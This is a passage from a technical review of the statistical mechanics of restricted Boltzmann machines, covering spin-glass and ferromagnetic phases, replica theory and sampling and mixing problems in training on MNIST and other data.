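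The growth equation for small weights explains the lower limit on b. The variance of the data along the pattern is about N_v c², so the weights grow along the pattern at that rate, while weight decay shrinks them at the rate N_v/b. The machine learns the pattern only if b > 1/c². The replica-symmetric equations give the same threshold. Below it, they also have paramagnetic and spin-glass solutions. In all the tests by Fachechi and colleagues, the spin-glass solution had the lowest free energy whenever its overlap was nonzero. Above the threshold, only the solution aligned with the pattern remains.

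The upper limit comes from the noise. If only the penalty and the noise acted, each weight would have variance bT/N_v. Inside a valley with overlap q, the input x to a hidden unit would then fluctuate with variance V = bT(1 − q). Summing over a Gaussian hidden unit multiplies the probability of a configuration by exp(x²/2), and the average of this factor is infinite once V reaches 1. This argument is rough, but the replica-symmetric solution does require V < 1. Since q cannot exceed c² in a machine that reproduces the data, the condition becomes

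T < 1/(b(1 − c²))

Together the two limits leave a window for the regularisation:

| Wrong entries per example | b must exceed | Upper limit on b at T = 0.02 | Upper limit on b at T = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 260 | 18 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 78 | 5.2 |
| 35% | 11 | 55 | 3.7 (no window) |

The window closes when T exceeds c²/(1 − c²). The size of the hidden layer affects neither limit, although larger layers reproduce the pattern better.

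### Evidence for the glassy region

Above the upper limit, Fachechi and colleagues found no replica-symmetric solution and inferred that replica symmetry breaks. They did not solve the equations with broken symmetry, so the case rests on simulations with 200 visible units, 10,000 examples and persistent contrastive divergence. At T = 0.02, the measured magnetisation and overlap agreed well with the theory.

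They then compared T = 0.02 with T = 0.3 in machines with 60 hidden units, b = 30 and about 4 per cent of entries wrong, for which the limit is T = 0.2. Four measurements differed:

- Samples from one trained machine, started at 500 random configurations, formed a single group at T = 0.02 and many weakly correlated groups at T = 0.3.
- At T = 0.3 the autocorrelation of the units depended on how long the chain had already run, even after 100,000 updates. Physicists call this ageing.
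- At equilibrium, the response of the units to a small bias equals 1 minus their autocorrelation. At T = 0.3 the response departed from this rule in a way that suggests several timescales.
- Across 1,000 training runs, the overlap had a narrow peak at the predicted value at T = 0.02 and a broad spread of low values at T = 0.3.

The groups of samples are the most direct evidence of a spin glass, because the data contain only one pattern and fitting it does not require additional valleys. Ageing and the anomalous response show that the chains had not reached equilibrium, which can happen without a spin glass. The spread of overlaps is weaker evidence than it looks, because each run contributes only one number, the mean square of the units' averages. The spread therefore reflects differences between trained machines, whereas replica symmetry breaking requires a spread in the overlaps between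 copies of the same machine.

The noise also damaged learning. Near and above the limit, an approximate likelihood first rose during training and then fell.

A high temperature T produces a glass because T is the temperature of the weights, while the units stay at temperature 1. Noise in training leaves a random part in the weights, which acts on the units as frozen disorder.

Ordinary training is much less noisy than this. Bayesian inference corresponds to T = 1/M, or 0.0001 with 10,000 examples. Fachechi and colleagues also estimate the T that matches the noise from small batches of examples. When 4 per cent of entries are wrong, their formula gives about 0.15 for a batch of one and 0.0015 for a batch of 100. The formula ignores the learning rate, which would lower both figures. With batches of 100, b would have to exceed about 4,000 before replica symmetry failed. Without weight decay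 the condition fails at every T, though a finite training run need not reach the equilibrium that the theory describes.

Sampling sometimes failed in machines with a wide hidden layer, even where the theory has a replica-symmetric solution. At T = 0.02, the states of machines with 40 hidden units became independent of their starting point after about ten updates. With 440 hidden units, most machines sampled correctly, but some still gave wrong overlaps after 100,000 updates. Fachechi and colleagues do not determine the cause.

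### When the weights are the spins

For copies of the weights, the random machine already gives the answer. Let N visible units connect to one hidden unit with weights βξ_i/√N, where each ξ_i is +1 or −1. Given M examples, the probability of a set of signs is proportional to the product over the examples of

cosh(β Σ_i ξ_i v_i / √N)

This is the distribution of the visible layer of another RBM, in which the signs ξ_i are the visible units, each example contributes one hidden unit, and the data are the weights. If the examples look random, the weights of this second machine have variance β²/N. In the notation of the random machine, this means σ⁴ = β⁴M/N. Its threshold σ = 1 therefore falls at

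M/N = 1/β⁴

Barra, Genovese and colleagues (2016), in *Phase transitions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines with generic priors*, linked the paramagnetic boundary to the training set size needed for good generalisation. Thériault (2025), in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, found a similar correspondence in dense Hopfield networks, whose units interact in groups larger than two. The region where such a network can learn from data coincides with the spin-glass phase of the same network storing random patterns.

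Huang (2018), in *Statistical mechanics of unsupervised feature learning in a restricted Boltzmann machine*, studied how well the true signs can be inferred when a machine of this kind generates the data. The replica calculation gives the same threshold. Below it, nothing about the signs can be inferred from the examples. Above it, the overlap between the inferred and true signs grows in proportion to the number of examples beyond the threshold. With 784 visible units, the threshold is about 1,900 examples at β = 0.8 and 380 at β = 1.2.

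Huang also reported an entropy crisis. The entropy per weight measures how many sets of signs remain plausible, and it cannot be negative. Below the learning threshold, Huang calculated it as ln 2 − αβ²/2, where α = M/N. This becomes negative once α exceeds 2 ln 2/β². For β below 0.85, that happens before the learning threshold. Huang inferred that the overlap must jump before this point, in a discontinuous transition with replica symmetry breaking, but did not solve the equations for it.

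The entropy crisis arises because Huang obtained the entropy by differentiating the free energy with respect to β, which is correct only if the logarithm of the probability is proportional to β. In this model each example contributes ln cosh(βx), which is not proportional to β. The definition of entropy gives ln 2 − αK instead, where K is the mean of ln cosh(βx) minus β²/2, and x is Gaussian with mean β and variance 1. At β = 0.8, K is 0.076, so the entropy at the learning threshold is 0.51, not far below its starting value of 0.69. For weaker features, K is close to β⁴/4 and the entropy at the threshold is about 0.44. Huang found no crisis in a Hopfield approximation of the same problem, where the exponent is proportional to the parameter, so the derivative is valid. Correcting the entropy leaves the threshold at 1/β⁴ but removes the argument for a jump.

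### A student with the wrong strength

*Modeling Structured Data Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines in the Teacher-Student Setting* (Thériault, Tosello and Tantari, 2024) also uses copies of the weights. A teacher RBM of strength β* generates the data, and a student that assumes strength β infers the teacher's patterns. Both have a small fixed number of hidden units. The student's magnetisation is the overlap of its weights with the teacher's, and q is the overlap between two students inferred from the same data. *The effect of priors on Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Manzan and Tantari, 2024) analyses the same setting for units and weights that range from binary to Gaussian.

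For a teacher with one hidden unit and β* = 0.8, the replica-symmetric equations give these phases:

| Student's β | Examples per visible unit | Phase of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Below 4.3 | Paramagnetic |
| 0.6 | Above 4.3 | Ferromagnetic |
| 0.8 | Below 2.4 | Paramagnetic |
| 0.8 | Above 2.4 | Ferromagnetic |
| 1.0 | Below 1.0 | Paramagnetic |
| 1.0 | 1.0 to about 2.6 | Spin glass |
| 1.0 | Above about 2.6 | Ferromagnetic |

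A student that assumes too weak a signal needs more data, while one that assumes too strong a signal fits chance regularities in the examples. In the spin-glass phase, two such students are partly correlated with each other but uncorrelated with the teacher. More data or a lower β, which acts as stronger regularisation, can move the student out of this phase.

Replica symmetry should be exact when the student's strength, number of hidden units and distribution of weights match the teacher's. Simulations with 512 visible units agree with the equations in this case and when only the number of hidden units differs. Thériault and colleagues expect corrections from replica symmetry breaking when β and β* differ but have not calculated them, so the boundary at 2.6 is approximate.

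If the teacher's patterns are uncorrelated, extra hidden units in either machine do not change the amount of data needed. Correlated patterns require less data. The student's extra hidden units freeze in directions unrelated to any teacher pattern and are described by the replica-symmetric equations of the random machine. Replica symmetry fails in that machine's spin-glass phase, so it probably fails for the extra units too, even in a student that has learned every pattern.

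### Training by maximum likelihood

Practitioners train weights by increasing the likelihood, and the strength of the weights changes during training. Xu, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2025), in *Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, criticise earlier replica studies for drawing weights from a probability distribution with a fixed strength. They analyse gradient training directly, using proofs instead of the replica method, in the limit where the numbers of visible units and examples grow together while the number of hidden units stays fixed.

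They proved that the log-likelihood then approaches a simpler function. In its gradient, the model average of v_i h_a becomes a sum of the weights of unit i, each multiplied by the average of a product of hidden units. A computer can calculate these averages exactly for about 20 hidden units, so training needs no Markov chain.

For data made of Gaussian noise plus a few hidden directions, they showed that the RBM begins to detect the directions at the best threshold any efficient method can reach. At this threshold, which is again M/N = 1/β⁴ in Huang's notation, the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix separates from the noise. Maximum likelihood therefore needs no explicit regularisation to start learning, and no more data than the best efficient method. The result does not cover hidden layers that grow with the visible layer, where the simulations of Fachechi and colleagues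 had difficulties.

### Few examples and many possible models

*Replica symmetry breaking and clustering phase transitions in undersampled restricted Boltzmann machines* (2024), by Jorge Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz, Thomas Tulinski and colleagues, studies RBMs trained on too few examples. Fachechi and colleagues cite it as a step towards more realistic data and the study of overfitting. *Replica Theory of Spherical Boltzmann Machine Ensembles* (2026), by Tulinski, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues, solves a simpler model, in which the number of examples K can be as small as one. This model replaces the two layers with N real-valued units that interact in pairs and whose squares sum to N. The replicas are copies of the units, and the interactions come from noisy training, as in the work of Fachechi and colleagues.

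In this model the units can align only with the strongest direction of the interaction matrix or its mirror image, so the model has at most two valleys and cannot form a spin glass, which has many. Scarce data or strong noise can still put the valleys in the wrong place. When all the examples lie along one line, there is a phase in which the samples align with the strongest direction of the matrix, but neither the samples nor that direction overlap with the data. Weaker regularisation restores the overlap.

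Regularisation that is too weak causes the opposite problem. As it weakens, the machine learns more and more directions of the data, including those that contain only noise. If most of the variance lies along D directions, the penalty strength γ must exceed

γ_c = χδ + Dχ²/K

where χ is the largest eigenvalue among the remaining directions, in a matrix of overlaps between the examples, and δ is the fraction of variance that the D directions leave unexplained. For 800 examples of a bump at random positions on a ring of 1,000 units, two directions suffice and γ_c is only about 0.00005. Simulations with a much larger γ agreed closely with the replica-symmetric theory.

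Noise in training can reduce overfitting. With K examples on a line, a machine trained at low temperature overfits, giving its training examples a higher likelihood than its own samples. This difference disappears at a training temperature of K, and a test example unlike the training data received its highest probability near that temperature. Fachechi and colleagues average the loss over the examples instead of summing it, so this temperature is 1 in their units. In their binary machine with b = 30 and 4 per cent wrong entries, replica symmetry already fails at a temperature of 0.2.

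## Tests for spin-glass behaviour in machines trained on images

The calculations so far assume a particular form for the weights or the data. Two groups instead studied RBMs trained on images. Hartnett and colleagues found that samples from a machine trained on handwritten digits look more like samples from a spin glass than the digits themselves do. Pozas-Kerstjens, Muñoz-Gil and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient training of energy-based models via spin-glass control*, argued that training drives a machine out of the spin-glass phase. These conclusions seem to conflict, but the experiments measured different quantities, and a machine with a few learned valleys could produce both results.

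### Triangles among samples of digits

Hartnett and colleagues trained a machine with 784 visible and 500 hidden units on MNIST, after setting every non-zero pixel to 1. They then repeated the triangle test they had used on random weights, measuring distance as the fraction of pixels that differed. In a spin glass, 75 per cent of the triangles should be isosceles with a short base.

Almost all triangles among the training images were close to equilateral. Triangles among the machine's samples fell into two overlapping groups, one close to equilateral and the other with a shortest side about 0.1 (78 pixels) shorter than the other two. With the dividing line at 0.06, about 40 per cent of the sample triangles counted as isosceles, and moving the line changed this figure by a few percentage points.

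They also sorted 150 samples by similarity. The table of distances between the samples showed strong blocks, like those of a random machine at low temperature. The table for 150 training images showed weaker blocks, like those of a random machine near its threshold. Other hidden-layer sizes and a set of object outlines gave similar results.

Hartnett and colleagues concluded that trained RBMs are ultrametric to a significant degree. But an RBM with enough hidden units can match any distribution, including the triangles formed by the distances between its samples. They therefore expected the resemblance to a spin glass to hold for fairly large machines but fade for much larger ones.

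The samples clearly differ from the data on this measure, but the cause need not be a spin glass. Suppose a machine has n equally likely valleys, all equally far apart. Three samples form an isosceles triangle with a short base when exactly two of them share a valley, which has probability 3(n − 1)/n²:

| Number of valleys | Isosceles triangles |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 6 | 42% |
| 10 | 27% |
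| 50 | 6% |

Six or seven learned valleys would give the measured 40 per cent, and two, as in the machine with one hidden unit, would give the full 75 per cent. Real valleys differ in size and distance, so we cannot infer their number from the measured share. The share does show that an ordinary machine with a few clusters can be mistaken for something between a paramagnet and a spin glass.

The sampling procedure makes the result even harder to interpret. Hartnett and colleagues started their chains at MNIST images and did not report how many sweeps they ran. A chain started at an image soon settles in a nearby valley, where it loses that image's individual features and keeps only those typical of the valley. If chains never leave their valleys, two in the same valley end up closer together than their starting images were, while chains in different valleys stay apart. Near-equilateral triangles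 then become isosceles. Roussel and colleagues saw chains stay trapped in machines trained on images of the digits 0 and 1. Starting a second set of chains at random configurations would have shown whether the triangles depend on the starting point.

Poor sampling can also hide spin-glass behaviour. *Self-Supervised Learning of Generative Spin-Glasses with Normalizing Flows* (2020) trained neural networks to imitate a spin glass by turning random noise into configurations. Samples from parallel tempering and from one of the networks showed the expected change in the overlaps as the system entered the spin-glass phase, but samples from a network that had collapsed onto part of the distribution did not.

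### How close ten sweeps come to the lowest energy

Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues chose a problem small enough to solve exactly. Each image has 4×4 pixels, and every column is either all black or all white. Excluding the two uniform images leaves 14, of which they used 10 for training and 4 for testing. The machine had 16 visible and 1,000 hidden units, each taking the value +1 or −1, and no biases. A computer can sum over all 65,536 visible configurations, which gives the exact gradient and the exact lowest energy at every stage of training.

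They trained 100 machines with each of four methods: the exact gradient, contrastive divergence with ten sweeps, persistent chains with ten sweeps, and a method of their own. To judge how hard a machine was to sample, they started at a random visible configuration, ran ten sweeps, and divided the energy of the final configuration by the machine's lowest energy. A ratio of 1 means the ten sweeps found a lowest-energy configuration.

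In conventionally trained machines the ratio started low and rose steeply later in training, and it rose sooner when the estimate of the model average was better. Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues took this as a sign that trained machines differ fundamentally from a spin glass.

However, a paramagnet also has a low ratio, so a low ratio is not evidence of a spin glass. They report that in an untrained machine with 20 visible and 1,000 hidden units and Glorot's starting weights, ten sweeps reach at most about a third of the lowest energy. These weights have σ = 0.53, well below the spin-glass threshold of 1. A paramagnet's average energy is −N_v N_h times the variance of the weights, or about −39 here, while the lowest energy is about −175. Even a perfect sampler would therefore reach a ratio of only about 0.22, because at this temperature the Boltzmann distribution gives the lowest-energy configurations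 almost no probability.

A high ratio does not mean that a chain mixes quickly either, because the ratio is also close to 1 for a chain trapped in one deep valley of a ferromagnet.

The singular values of the trained weights are more informative. Every training method produced four that were far larger than the rest. Four column values determine each image, and over all 14 images the variance is 4.6 along three directions, 2.3 along a fourth, and zero along the other twelve. A mode grows from small weights only if the variance along it exceeds 1, so the machine should learn exactly four modes. This result fits the predicted path of training from the paramagnetic into the ferromagnetic phase, but 16 visible units are too few for a sharp transition.

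Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues also give two theoretical arguments that a well-trained machine should not be a spin glass. First, a spin glass has exponentially many low-energy valleys, but the number of patterns a network can store grows only in proportion to its size, so a spin glass has too many valleys for stable memories. Second, common datasets are not strongly ultrametric, so samples from a well-trained machine should not be either, whereas a spin glass always produces ultrametric samples. They cite Hartnett and colleagues for the contrast with the data, but the samples in that comparison came from a machine that had finished training. Both arguments are about an ideally trained machine, and a real one may fall short of that.

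### Weights built from patterns

The method that Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues propose restricts the weights so that a spin glass never forms. They choose K patterns, each of which assigns +1 or −1 to every visible and hidden unit, and set

W_ia = (1/√K) Σ_k ξ_i(k) ξ_a(k)

Here ξ_i(k) is the value of visible unit i in pattern k, and ξ_a(k) is the value of hidden unit a. Training adjusts the patterns, which determine the weights. With one pattern there is no frustration, and the pattern and its mirror image are the two lowest-energy configurations. With very many random patterns the weights become independent Gaussian variables, as in a spin glass. Between these extremes, the construction resembles Hopfield's memory, which can store at most about 0.14 patterns per unit. The advice is therefore to choose the number of patterns, K, large enough for the data and then add hidden units until K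 is far below the total number of units.

This rule comes from the one-layer model and is less reliable with two layers. When the visible units show one pattern, a hidden unit receives a signal proportional to N_v from that pattern and a random contribution proportional to √((K − 1)N_v) from the others. Neither depends on the number of hidden units. In the machine for 4×4 images, K was 8, under 1 per cent of all units but half the number of visible units. If the patterns are random, about 7 per cent of the hidden units then receive an input that contradicts the pattern. The patterns still lie close to low-energy configurations, but adding hidden units does not reduce this conflict.

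The patterns also supply an estimate of the model average without any sampling. Since each pattern lies near the bottom of a valley, one can average v_i h_a over the K patterns. Written out, the estimate is

(1/K) Σ_k ξ_i(k) ξ_a(k) = W_ia/√K

The supposed model average is thus the weight itself times a constant, so for a single weight the method amounts to following the data average with weight decay. Each update takes little computation, proportional to K, compared with 2kR for R chains of k sweeps. In the 4×4 experiment, that is 8 compared with about 41,000 for the persistent chains. But the estimate does not show whether the machine has formed a valley in the wrong place.

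Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues tested the method on three datasets:

- **4×4 bars.** They gave each machine the top row of an image and counted the wrong pixels in its reconstruction. The new method reconstructed unseen images after far fewer passes through the data than conventional training. They caution that this need not mean faster learning in general.
- **12×12 bars and stripes.** There are 8,188 images, and training used 6,550 of them. With 1,000 hidden units and 40 patterns, the errors on training and test images fell together, and the machine generated correct images that it had never seen.
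- **MNIST.** With 3,000 hidden units, the estimate without sampling led to strong overfitting. They then allowed the patterns to take any value between −1 and 1 and ran ten sweeps from each pattern to estimate the model average. With 190 patterns, the likelihoods on training and test images improved together and ended up comparable to those of standard RBMs, though not necessarily better.

A simple classifier that used the hidden units of the MNIST machine recognised 93.8 per cent of the test digits, compared with 92.0 per cent for a standard RBM. The standard machine had 300 hidden units, a tenth as many, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the patterns. The trained patterns did not look like digits, and sampling from a single pattern produced several different digits. This suggests that a pattern lies near several valleys rather than at the bottom of one.

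The experiments show that RBMs with restricted weights can learn these datasets, but not that unrestricted machines are spin glasses at any point. We have to check that claim separately.

### Whether the usual starting point is a bottleneck

Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues call the standard random start equivalent to a spin-glass model and therefore an unnecessary bottleneck. The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, which they have in mind, is a spin glass only when the weights are strong enough. In standard machines of the sizes that they trained, with plus-or-minus-1 units, the usual starting weights give these values of σ:

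| Visible × hidden units | σ with standard deviation 0.01 | σ with Glorot's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 16 × 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 144 × 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 784 × 3,000 | 0.39 | 0.90 |

All these values are below 1, so every one of these machines starts in the paramagnetic phase. Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues also write that practitioners avoid the spin glass by starting with small weights, and that their own conventionally trained machines began in the paramagnetic phase. Their clearest evidence of glassy behaviour at the start of training comes from untrained machines whose weights have a standard deviation of 10, which puts σ above 100 and is larger than anyone would use to start training.

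The remaining part of the claim, that thermal noise hides the training signal in a paramagnet, is true, but the delay is short because the modes grow exponentially. With 1,000 hidden units and starting weights of 0.01, a mode of the 4×4 data begins at a strength of about 0.3 and has to reach 1. With a variance of 4.6 and a learning rate of 0.01, this takes about 30 updates.

The same group, Muñoz-Gil, Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues, ran a more direct test in *Understanding and improving unsupervised training of Boltzmann machines*. For the 4×4 bars, they started machines with weights built from patterns, then dropped the patterns and trained with ordinary contrastive divergence or persistent chains. If the random start were the bottleneck, these machines should have learned faster. The machines scored far better on the ten-sweep ratio from the outset but learned worse than those with the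 usual random start.

Muñoz-Gil and colleagues attribute this to a "mirroring effect", in which a sweep leaves a random configuration largely unchanged. The cause is the echo that Thouless, Anderson and Palmer subtracted, whose size is Σ_a w_ia² for small weights. With weights of 0.01, the echo is 0.1 for 1,000 hidden units and 0.5 for 5,000. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues noticed the effect in conventional machines at about 5,000 hidden units, but machines with weights built from patterns showed it strongly at 1,000.

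Mirroring is especially harmful to contrastive divergence. If the chains start at the data and barely move, the estimated model average equals the data average and the update vanishes. The ten-sweep ratio is a flawed measure of sampling, since these machines had excellent ratios even though their chains hardly moved. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues nevertheless concluded that training in the spin-glass regime is inefficient and unnecessary. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that finding low energies quickly does not help training if the chains do not mix.

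### The claim that frustration grows with training

Another group holds that training makes sampling harder, and for the opposite reason. Manukian, Pei and colleagues (2020), in *Mode-Assisted Unsupervised Learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, agree that small random weights give a nearly uniform distribution, in which the model average of v_i h_a is close to 0.25 for 0/1 units. They say the machine becomes increasingly frustrated during training. They base this on an earlier paper by Pei, Manukian and Di Ventra, *Generating Weighted MAX-2-SAT Instances of Tunable Difficulty with Frustrated Loops* (2019), which proposes a frustration index for monitoring training when the likelihood takes too much computation to calculate.

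Their remedy replaces the model average in some updates with the value of v_i h_a in the lowest-energy configuration, which lowers the probability of whichever valley is currently deepest. These updates are rare at first and later make up at most one in ten. On MNIST with 16 hidden units, the average log-likelihood reached −136.4, against −140.4 for the best persistent chains in an earlier comparison.

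Whether frustration grows depends on its definition. Manukian and colleagues describe it as the degeneracy of the low-energy states, or roughly how many configurations are close to the lowest energy. Another possible measure is the share of the total weight that even the best configuration leaves unsatisfied. Without biases this share cannot exceed one half, because flipping all visible units swaps the satisfied and unsatisfied connections. A random machine with 500 units in each layer starts at about 46 per cent, whatever the scale of its weights, so by this measure frustration can hardly grow, and it should fall as training adds a few strong modes.

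Manukian and colleagues' measurements do not show whether the machines were spin glasses. In 200 small machines, the values of the hidden units became almost fully determined as training went on, once the visible units were in their most probable configuration. This happens whenever the weights become strong, in a ferromagnet as well as in a spin glass. The remedy's success does not prove frustration either, because lowering the deepest valley also helps a machine whose learned valleys have the wrong proportions.

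### Heating and cooling a trained machine

*Characterization of Phase Transitions with the Annealed Importance Sampling Algorithm* comes closest to measuring the phase of a trained machine. Annealed importance sampling starts many chains in a simple distribution, changes it in small steps into the machine's distribution, and weights each chain to correct for not reaching equilibrium at each step. Prat Pou and colleagues applied the method at a range of temperatures to two machines trained on MNIST, where T = 1 is the machine as trained.

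The first machine had 20 hidden units, few enough for an exact calculation. Its behaviour changed at 1/T ≈ 1 and again at about 1.5, so training had left it close to a transition. The second had 500 hidden units and was trained for 20 passes through the data. Its behaviour changed at 1/T ≈ 0.8, so it was on the cold side of its transition at T = 1. This roughly matches Decelle and colleagues' theory, in which training takes the machine just across the boundary of the ferromagnetic phase and keeps it nearby.

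These measurements cannot identify the kind of order the machine has below the transition. Prat Pou and colleagues used 0/1 units and defined m as the fraction of all units that are on, and q as the fraction that are on in both of two copies. With these definitions, a machine whose units fluctuate freely has m = 0.5 and q = 0.25, so nonzero values do not indicate order. To distinguish a ferromagnet from a spin glass, they would have had to measure how well the units align with the learned patterns.

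The estimated transition also depended on the sampler. For the larger machine, parallel tempering and a version of the method that starts from an estimate of each unit's average both gave 0.8. A version that starts from the uniform distribution gave about 1.2. Based on that estimate alone, the trained machine would have seemed to still be in the paramagnetic phase.

For random weights, Prat Pou and colleagues did carry out a proper test. They used two equal layers of 128, 256 or 512 units, drew 100 weight matrices for each size, and computed the Binder cumulant

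U = 1 − ⟨q⁴⟩/(3⟨q²⟩²)

where the averages run over pairs of copies and over weight matrices. U is 0 when q has a Gaussian distribution around zero and 2/3 when q has only one magnitude. At a transition its value hardly depends on the size of the system, so the curves for different sizes cross there. They crossed at T = 1.001, with an uncertainty of 0.003, and the exact value is 1. Nobody has yet published such a crossing for machines trained on images.

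### What a decisive test would measure

To settle the dispute, one would need the full distribution of overlaps between independent samples, from machines of several sizes. The Binder cumulant alone is not enough, because several learned valleys and a spin glass can both give it a value between 0 and 2/3. The distributions themselves look different, and the difference grows with size:

| Phase | Overlaps between independent samples | Change as the machine grows |
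|---|---|---|
| Paramagnetic | One peak | The peak narrows |
| Ferromagnetic, with several learned valleys | Separate peaks, matching the overlaps between clusters in the data | Each peak narrows and the gaps empty |
| Spin glass | A continuous spread up to a largest value | The spread remains and varies from one trained machine to the next |

MNIST images could be used to test machines of different sizes if one rescaled them, for example to 14×14, 28×28 and 56×56 pixels, and kept the ratio of the layer sizes fixed. A paramagnetic peak in the overlap distribution has a width of about 1/√N_v, which would shrink from 0.07 to 0.02 over this range. All the digits have a dark border, so any two images overlap strongly even if the machine has learned nothing about their shapes. One would therefore subtract each pixel's average before computing overlaps, and compare their distribution with that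 of the training images.

The chains must also mix. One would use parallel tempering, start half of the chains at data and half at random, and trust the result only if both halves gave the same distribution. This requirement limits the size of the machines, and small machines give less clear results. *State Hierarchy Induced by Correlated Spin Domains in short range spin glasses* describes the same difficulty for ordinary spin glasses, where physicists can equilibrate only small systems. It also notes that a large paramagnet passes the ultrametricity test trivially, because all its triangles are equilateral. Its remedy is to use only systems that contain triangles between different valleys, and to check whether the deviations from ultrametricity shrink as the system grows.

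Bachtis and colleagues have already done part of this work. They trained machines on real datasets of increasing dimension and found that the first transition during training sharpens with size, as the onset of ferromagnetism does. Their result covers the point when the first mode emerges, but not late training, when many modes are active and Decelle and Furtlehner could no longer tell learned patterns from noise.

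## Training on handwritten digits with too few sampling steps

The phase of machines trained on images is unsettled partly because few experimenters checked whether their chains had mixed. Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane focused on this check in 2021, measuring the mixing time at many stages of training and comparing it with k, the number of sweeps used for each gradient estimate. Training is in the equilibrium regime while k exceeds the mixing time and in the out-of-equilibrium regime once k falls below it. They conclude that most published machines are in the out-of-equilibrium regime, where the machine's Boltzmann distribution can differ greatly from that of the data even when its samples look good.

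### The experiment

The training data were the first 10,000 MNIST images, converted to black and white. Each machine had 784 visible and 500 hidden units, all with values 0 or 1. Training used a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 500 images, 500 chains and no weight decay, and ran for about 200,000 updates. To isolate the effect of k, Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane started every chain from a random configuration at every update. They trained one machine each with k = 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 10,000. Training on a graphics card took less than an hour with k = 10 and about two days with k = 10,000.

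They saved copies of each machine along the way and generated 1,000 samples from each copy, again from random starts, but now for up to 100,000 sweeps. Generation therefore repeats the training procedure exactly for the first k sweeps and then continues past it. At many points they compared the samples with the images, using several measures:

- the difference between the two covariance matrices of the pixels;
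- the difference between the two spatial power spectra, which describe how much coarse and fine structure the images contain;
- how often a sample's nearest neighbour is another sample and how often it is a real image, which should be equally frequent if the two sets are indistinguishable;
- the size of a compressed file that mixes samples with real images, which is too small when the samples lack variety.

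### How the mixing time grows

They estimated the mixing time from both the autocorrelation function and chains with different starts. The autocorrelation function gave a usable relaxation time only for the machine trained with k = 10,000, because most of the others had not settled after 100,000 sweeps. That relaxation time rose throughout training, to about 1,000 sweeps.

Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane treat the relaxation time as a lower bound on the number of sampling steps, k, that training needs. They take as a safe upper bound the time after which chains started from images and chains started from random states give the same results.

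| k | Updates after which k is too small |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 1,000 |
| 500 | About 10,000 |
| 10,000 | About 100,000 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of updates thus raises the required k by a factor of 20 to 50.

### Accuracy and sampling cost

Some of this slowing is unavoidable. Training makes the visible units depend on one another, and these dependencies pass through the hidden units, so each sweep carries over more of the previous state. Dabelow and Ueda (2022), in *Three Learning Stages and Accuracy-Efficiency Tradeoff of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, measured how much slowing a given accuracy costs. They measured accuracy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence Δ from the target distribution to the machine's distribution, which is zero when the two agree. They measured the cost by the integrated autocorrelation time

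τ = 1 + 2 Σ g(n)/g(0)

where g(n) is the average correlation between a visible unit's values n sweeps apart, and the sum runs over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Matching the precision of R independent samples takes about τR sweeps.

In their experiments training passes through three stages. At the start, the machine learns how often each unit is on, and Δ falls while τ stays at 1. This stage ends when Δ reaches the total correlation of the target, which is the smallest divergence that any model with independent units can achieve. Next the machine learns correlations, and Δ falls only as τ rises, roughly as

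Δ ≈ C τ^(−α)

where C is the total correlation. In most of their examples α was close to one half, so halving the divergence quadruples the autocorrelation time, and reducing it to a tenth of C takes a τ of about 100. In the last stage, which they call degradation, τ keeps rising but Δ stops improving or gets worse. The cause may be too few hidden units, overfitting, or chains that are too short.

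The curve hardly depended on the number of hidden units, the number of training examples, or whether the chains started at the data or persisted between updates. These choices mainly determined how far along the curve a machine got before it degraded. The target mattered more. For measurements of a quantum spin chain along one axis, α was again about one half, but along another axis it was between 6 and 8, so improving accuracy there took far less sampling.

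MNIST is too large to compute the divergence exactly, so Dabelow and Ueda used approximate measures, for example by merging pixels into groups. Machines with 256 or more hidden units showed a similar pattern, while one with 32 hardly improved after the first stage.

They call the trade-off an intrinsic limitation of the RBM, but their evidence is numerical and the relation cannot hold as a strict bound. If the target is itself an RBM with moderate weights, a machine can match it exactly at a finite τ. The relation concerns Gibbs sampling, and a different sampler would have a different τ. A chain that stays in one valley also gives far too small an estimate of τ, as in the machine with one hidden unit.

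Training with a small k gives worse results than the trade-off requires. Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane found that, after about 40,600 updates, a machine trained with k = 10 relaxed far more slowly and represented the data less well than one trained with k = 10,000. Dabelow and Ueda suggest setting k in proportion to the current τ, which persistent chains provide without extra computation. In a preliminary test on 35-pixel digits, this gave better accuracy than a fixed k of 1, but the trade-off remained.

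### Samples are best after k sweeps

As long as k, the number of sampling sweeps per training update, is large enough, samples improve as the chain gets longer until their quality levels off. Once k is too small, their quality peaks and then declines. Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane found the peak at about k sweeps for every k they tried. A machine trained with k = 100 for nearly 200,000 updates produced good samples of all ten digits after 118 sweeps. After almost 200,000 sweeps, nearly all its samples were upright 1s, whether the chains had started at random or from real images.

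The same peak appeared in the other datasets. Long chains produced too many trousers and shoes when the model was trained on clothing images, and darker faces when it was trained on photographs of celebrities.

The mixing time rose most abruptly on human genetic data, which covered 805 positions in the genomes of 5,008 individuals. The machine had 100 hidden units. It mixed in 10 to 50 sweeps until about 3,000 updates, but the mixing time then rose above 10,000 sweeps, so even the largest k was too small. After 100 sweeps, samples from a machine trained with k = 100 covered the clusters in the data well, but after 1,000 sweeps they had gathered in a small part of them. A mixing time measured early in training therefore does not reliably predict later ones.

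The position of the peak follows from the gradient. The weights stop changing when the data average equals the estimated model average, which, for chains started at random, is the average after exactly k sweeps. Training therefore makes a chain of k sweeps reproduce the data's statistics, but it does not constrain what the chain does afterwards. The chain's statistics continue to change after k sweeps unless it has already reached equilibrium.

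### One mode trained with too few sweeps

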